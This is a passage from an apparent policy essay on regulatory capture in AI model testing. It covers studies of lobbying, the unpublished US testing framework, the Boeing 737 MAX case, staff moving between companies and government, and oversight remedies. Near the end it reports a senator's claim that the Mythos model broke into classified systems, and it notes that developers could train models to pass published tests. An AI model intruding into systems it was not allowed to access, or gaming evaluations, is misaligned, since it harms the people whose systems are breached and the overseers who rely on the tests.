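A company could also overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone give companies control over what regulators know.

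This is fairly good evidence against one route to capture. But because anyone can read a public comment, a company may save its detailed evidence for a private briefing. A company may also cite few sources because it believes officials will take its word, which would fit the concern about status. The study did not measure whether officials acted on what they read.

The team had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters, 38 produced 55% of the self-citations, and they included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. Officials should check who produced the evidence in a comment, regardless of who submits it.

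Public hearings raise the concern that legislators will adopt the industry's way of describing AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. In the first, Sam Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't do so. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the caveat.

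The direction of influence is not always clear. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, saying that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have picked up the cliché from Dally's testimony. The paper also gives two different totals for the witnesses, 16 and 21, so the industry's exact share is uncertain.

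*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) took a broader approach, listing 27 mechanisms and finding 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The results depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own discussions, but in only 3% of the 75 sampled from Reuters. Two people labelled each article, and before discussing their disagreements, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100.

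The team calls the study descriptive and does not claim to measure how much capture has occurred. Most of the 249 instances are attempts at influence under Wei and colleagues' definition, and someone would still have to show that each led to a worse policy. None of these studies observed a private technical briefing, where most contact with engineers takes place.

### The case for close contact

In complex industries such as petroleum, aviation and nuclear power, the knowledge that regulators need often exists only inside the companies. *Beyond regulatory capture* (2018), a paper by Rebecca Slayton and Aaron Clark-Ginsberg on protecting critical infrastructure, starts from this problem and argues that the focus on capture has limited how people understand expertise. It proposes instead that regulators and companies can produce expertise together. An official who works through a safety standard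 with engineers may learn things that neither side knew at the start.

A regulator that refuses this contact may not understand the technology well enough to enforce its rules, which has much the same result as capture even if nobody has persuaded officials to be lenient. One expert told Wei and colleagues that Facebook had been able to carry racially targeted housing advertisements because enforcement staff did not understand what was happening, and that technology companies had sometimes broken established rules for ten years in this way.

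An agency that avoided AI companies might hear mainly from people who want to slow the technology to protect their own incomes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Dean Ball wrote before he joined OpenAI, points out that AI threatens established groups in education, healthcare, law, finance and the media.

It can be hard to tell whether officials have learned from a company or been captured by it. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise are less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. The staff in those offices may have learned that such rules would not work, or they may have absorbed the industry's opinion of them. When an official objects to a rule, a supervisor could ask them to explain the objection without the company's help, then see whether a specialist with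 no stake in the outcome agrees. Contact that leaves officials better able to explain their objections this way is usually worth the risk. The agency has learned very little if its officials need the same engineer to explain the same point a year later.

### The unpublished US framework

Companies' influence on the US framework for testing advanced models is difficult to judge because the government keeps the result secret. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the spring, when an unsigned draft would have made the scheme mandatory. The order President Trump signed on 2 June made it voluntary. The companies therefore had a chance to weaken the scheme, but the administration had opposed most AI regulation from the start and may have needed no persuading.

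On 4 August, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss the finished framework, and the companies agreed to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The article names companies but not the people they sent, so it is unclear whether any engineers took part.

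The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, state of the art and a risk to national security. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined the last two terms. Models with publicly downloadable weights appear to fall outside the framework.

Smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights disagreed about how this would affect them. An exemption could help them catch up by removing some obstacles. But customers might prefer a closed model that seemed to have government approval, and some of these developers did not know whether they could submit a model. The exemption would also leave out the downloadable Chinese models that most worry officials in Washington.

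Other critics raised conflicting objections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared a burdensome licensing system under another name. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to take charge.

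The government has said very little in reply and does not appear to have answered the smaller developers in public. The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 9 September a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

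The government can reasonably keep parts of the framework secret without hiding which models it covers. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the framework's main use is to give the government an early look at new models, which could help its own cyber operations. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train their models to pass. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that US export rules have for decades published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the capabilities that trigger a review and keeping the tests secret.

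The evidence does not establish capture. Large companies had better access than small ones, which meets part of the definition, but outsiders cannot compare the final text with what those companies asked for. At least one reported term would inconvenience the large companies by limiting their own employees' access to a model during the review. This limit might also keep out the engineers who could help evaluators fix a broken test. Publishing the text would let smaller developers and independent researchers judge whether the large companies had gained an unfair advantage.

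### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In a well-documented case, Boeing technical staff misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the 737 MAX. The aircraft had a new flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. The FAA group that had to decide how much extra training pilots would need relied on Boeing's technical pilots to explain how the aircraft's systems worked.

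Boeing first designed MCAS for an unusual manoeuvre at high speed, then extended it to low speeds. In August 2016 the FAA group provisionally decided that pilots needed only computer-based training. Three months later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

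According to the statement of facts that Boeing accepted in 2021, the two pilots then kept the change from the FAA group. In January 2017 Forkner reminded the group to leave MCAS out of its report, saying the system operated far outside normal flight. The final report that July did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals that most pilots used. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid a demand for simulator training. A congressional investigation found that Boeing would have had to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the training were required.

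Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. Forkner was the only person charged. His lawyers said Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud. In 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and a judge later rejected a plea deal. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, after another settlement.

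The case is a good reason not to assume that technical staff are more candid than policy staff. Forkner's technical expertise made him more persuasive, but he wasn't impartial, because his job included getting a particular decision from the regulator. Officials should ask whether an AI company has given its engineers a similar goal, such as launching a model by a certain date.

The missing information had reached the FAA, but not the officials who needed it. Other Boeing employees had disclosed the extended system to different FAA officials, who judged whether the aircraft met safety standards. AI companies deal with at least as many separate offices. A developer could tell CAISI about a weakness and leave the Commerce Department's export officials unaware of it, without lying to anyone.

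The comparison is weaker in other respects. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, but US testing bodies cannot block the release of a model. Boeing designed MCAS and could say exactly when it would operate, whereas AI developers discover many of their models' abilities by experiment. An AI engineer who gives officials a wrong answer is therefore more likely to be honestly mistaken, and dishonesty would be harder to prove. Government evaluators with access to a model can look for abilities that its developer never mentioned, while the FAA's training group was less likely to find an automatic system that the pilots had described as almost irrelevant. A developer can also replace a model within weeks, so even a true answer may soon be out of date.

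### Staff who move between companies and government

Testing bodies depend on people from the companies they test. Paul Christiano led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before becoming head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in 2024. Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to UK AISI, where he became chief scientist. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. The two institutes would have found it much harder to design serious tests without people like these.

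People also move from government to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, led it when it signed its testing agreement with Anthropic in August 2024. She left government in early 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. No public evidence suggests that she favoured the company while in office. Still, an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it, even if the two have never discussed a job.

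More cases are known from policy work than from testing. Birhane and colleagues found ten in the news articles they studied: six in the United States, three in the UK and one in France. In four, the official held a stake in a company while in office. One expert told Wei and colleagues that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had joined Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The hire may have helped Microsoft get the second seat, but Microsoft was also one of the largest companies in the field and might have got it anyway.

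US law makes it a crime for federal employees to work on a specific matter that affects their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption applies. The law also covers the finances of a spouse and of any company the employee is negotiating a job with. An evaluator who still owns Anthropic shares therefore generally cannot help test an Anthropic model. Ethics rules normally keep new federal employees away for a year from matters involving a former employer.

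Former employees may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a testing agreement, if they personally did substantial work on it. Senior officials must also wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency. In the UK and the EU, governments can attach conditions to former officials' new jobs for up to two years.

These rules mainly govern who may contact the government. They do not stop a former US evaluator from joining a developer and advising colleagues in private, although an evaluator's most valuable knowledge may be how the hidden tests work. An agency can protect itself by replacing the tests a departing evaluator knew. Enforcement also needs specialists. One academic told Wei and colleagues that ethics offices often don't know enough about the AI industry to recognise a conflict of interest.

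A long ban on changing jobs would reduce the risk further, but it would also make recruitment harder for agencies that already pay much less than AI companies. It makes more sense to keep new recruits off their former employer's models and let them test those of other companies.

### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy deals with every problem, and an agency with CAISI's budget could not afford all of them for every model.

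| Remedy | What it helps with | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's own tests | Officials can check a claim without trusting the company's account. | The agency needs skilled staff, computing power and time before the launch. |
| A second company or an independent expert | Someone else may notice what the developer left out. | A rival may exaggerate a flaw or learn trade secrets. Independent experts are scarce, and someone has to pay them. |
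| Written records | Officials can compare what a company said at different times and to different offices. | Engineers may speak less freely, and a leaked record could help attackers. |
| Direct access to named engineers | Officials can question the person who did the work, and the policy team cannot soften the answer. | The engineers lose time for safety work and may face legal risk. Officials may also come to rely on a few people they like. |
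| Disclosure of interests | Officials can take shares, past employers and job negotiations into account. | People lose some privacy, and disclosure achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. |
| Separating those who test from those who negotiate | Evaluators have less reason to soften a finding to save a deal. | Information can get lost between the teams, as it did at the FAA. |

The regulator does not have to test everything. Suppose a company makes 40 factual claims about a model and four are wrong. If officials choose ten at random and check them properly, they have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the errors, because the chance that all ten are correct is

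(30 × 29 × 28 × 27)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30.

The company must not know in advance which claims officials will check. Officials should also check every claim that a release decision depends on, since a random sample could easily miss one.

Governments could get more outside expertise by licensing private regulators to oversee AI companies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, argues that having several such regulators would give government more sources of data and expertise. Government could then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. But the AI companies would pay these regulators and might collude with them to evade the government's goals. The proposal would therefore still require a well-funded public body with enough expertise to check the private regulators' work, though it could save that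 body some effort.

Separating evaluators from negotiators is easy in principle, and the US government largely does it already. The difficulty is passing a finding from one group to the other without distorting it. Evaluators could send the negotiators a short written result with its main limitations, then attend any meeting where the company disputes it. The evaluators should not have to say what they would accept in return for a change to the model. Negotiators who want to describe a finding differently should ask the evaluators first.

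### Signs of good oversight

Outsiders seldom see technical meetings, so they have to judge oversight by what an agency does afterwards.

One good sign is that someone outside the company has reproduced its main claims and published enough detail for others to judge the work. UK AISI's reports on Mythos came close. An agency can still mislead people by reproducing only the easy or flattering claims, so it should say how it chose them and which claims it could not check.

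A healthy agency sometimes rejects a company's advice. CAISI and the NSA reportedly did so in June 2026, when they found Anthropic's first changes to Fable 5 inadequate. There is no correct rate of rejection, because an agency should usually accept good advice. But if an agency has accepted every contested request from a developer for two years, its supervisors should find out why. A log of each request, decision and reason would also let them see whether an agency that does refuse requests has refused anything important or only minor changes of wording.

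An agency should publish reasons that respond to the best objections, including those from smaller companies and civil society groups. Citing a comment is weak evidence that the comment had influence. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will survive in court. Readers can learn more if the agency names the evidence it found decisive and says what would change its mind.

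Finally, a good agency corrects its mistakes, including those that favoured the company. It should date each finding, name the model version it tested and, if the result changes, tell everyone who received the original. The NSA declined to comment on Senator Warner's claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems. A short public correction, or a confirmation if Warner was right, would have given legislators more reliable information.
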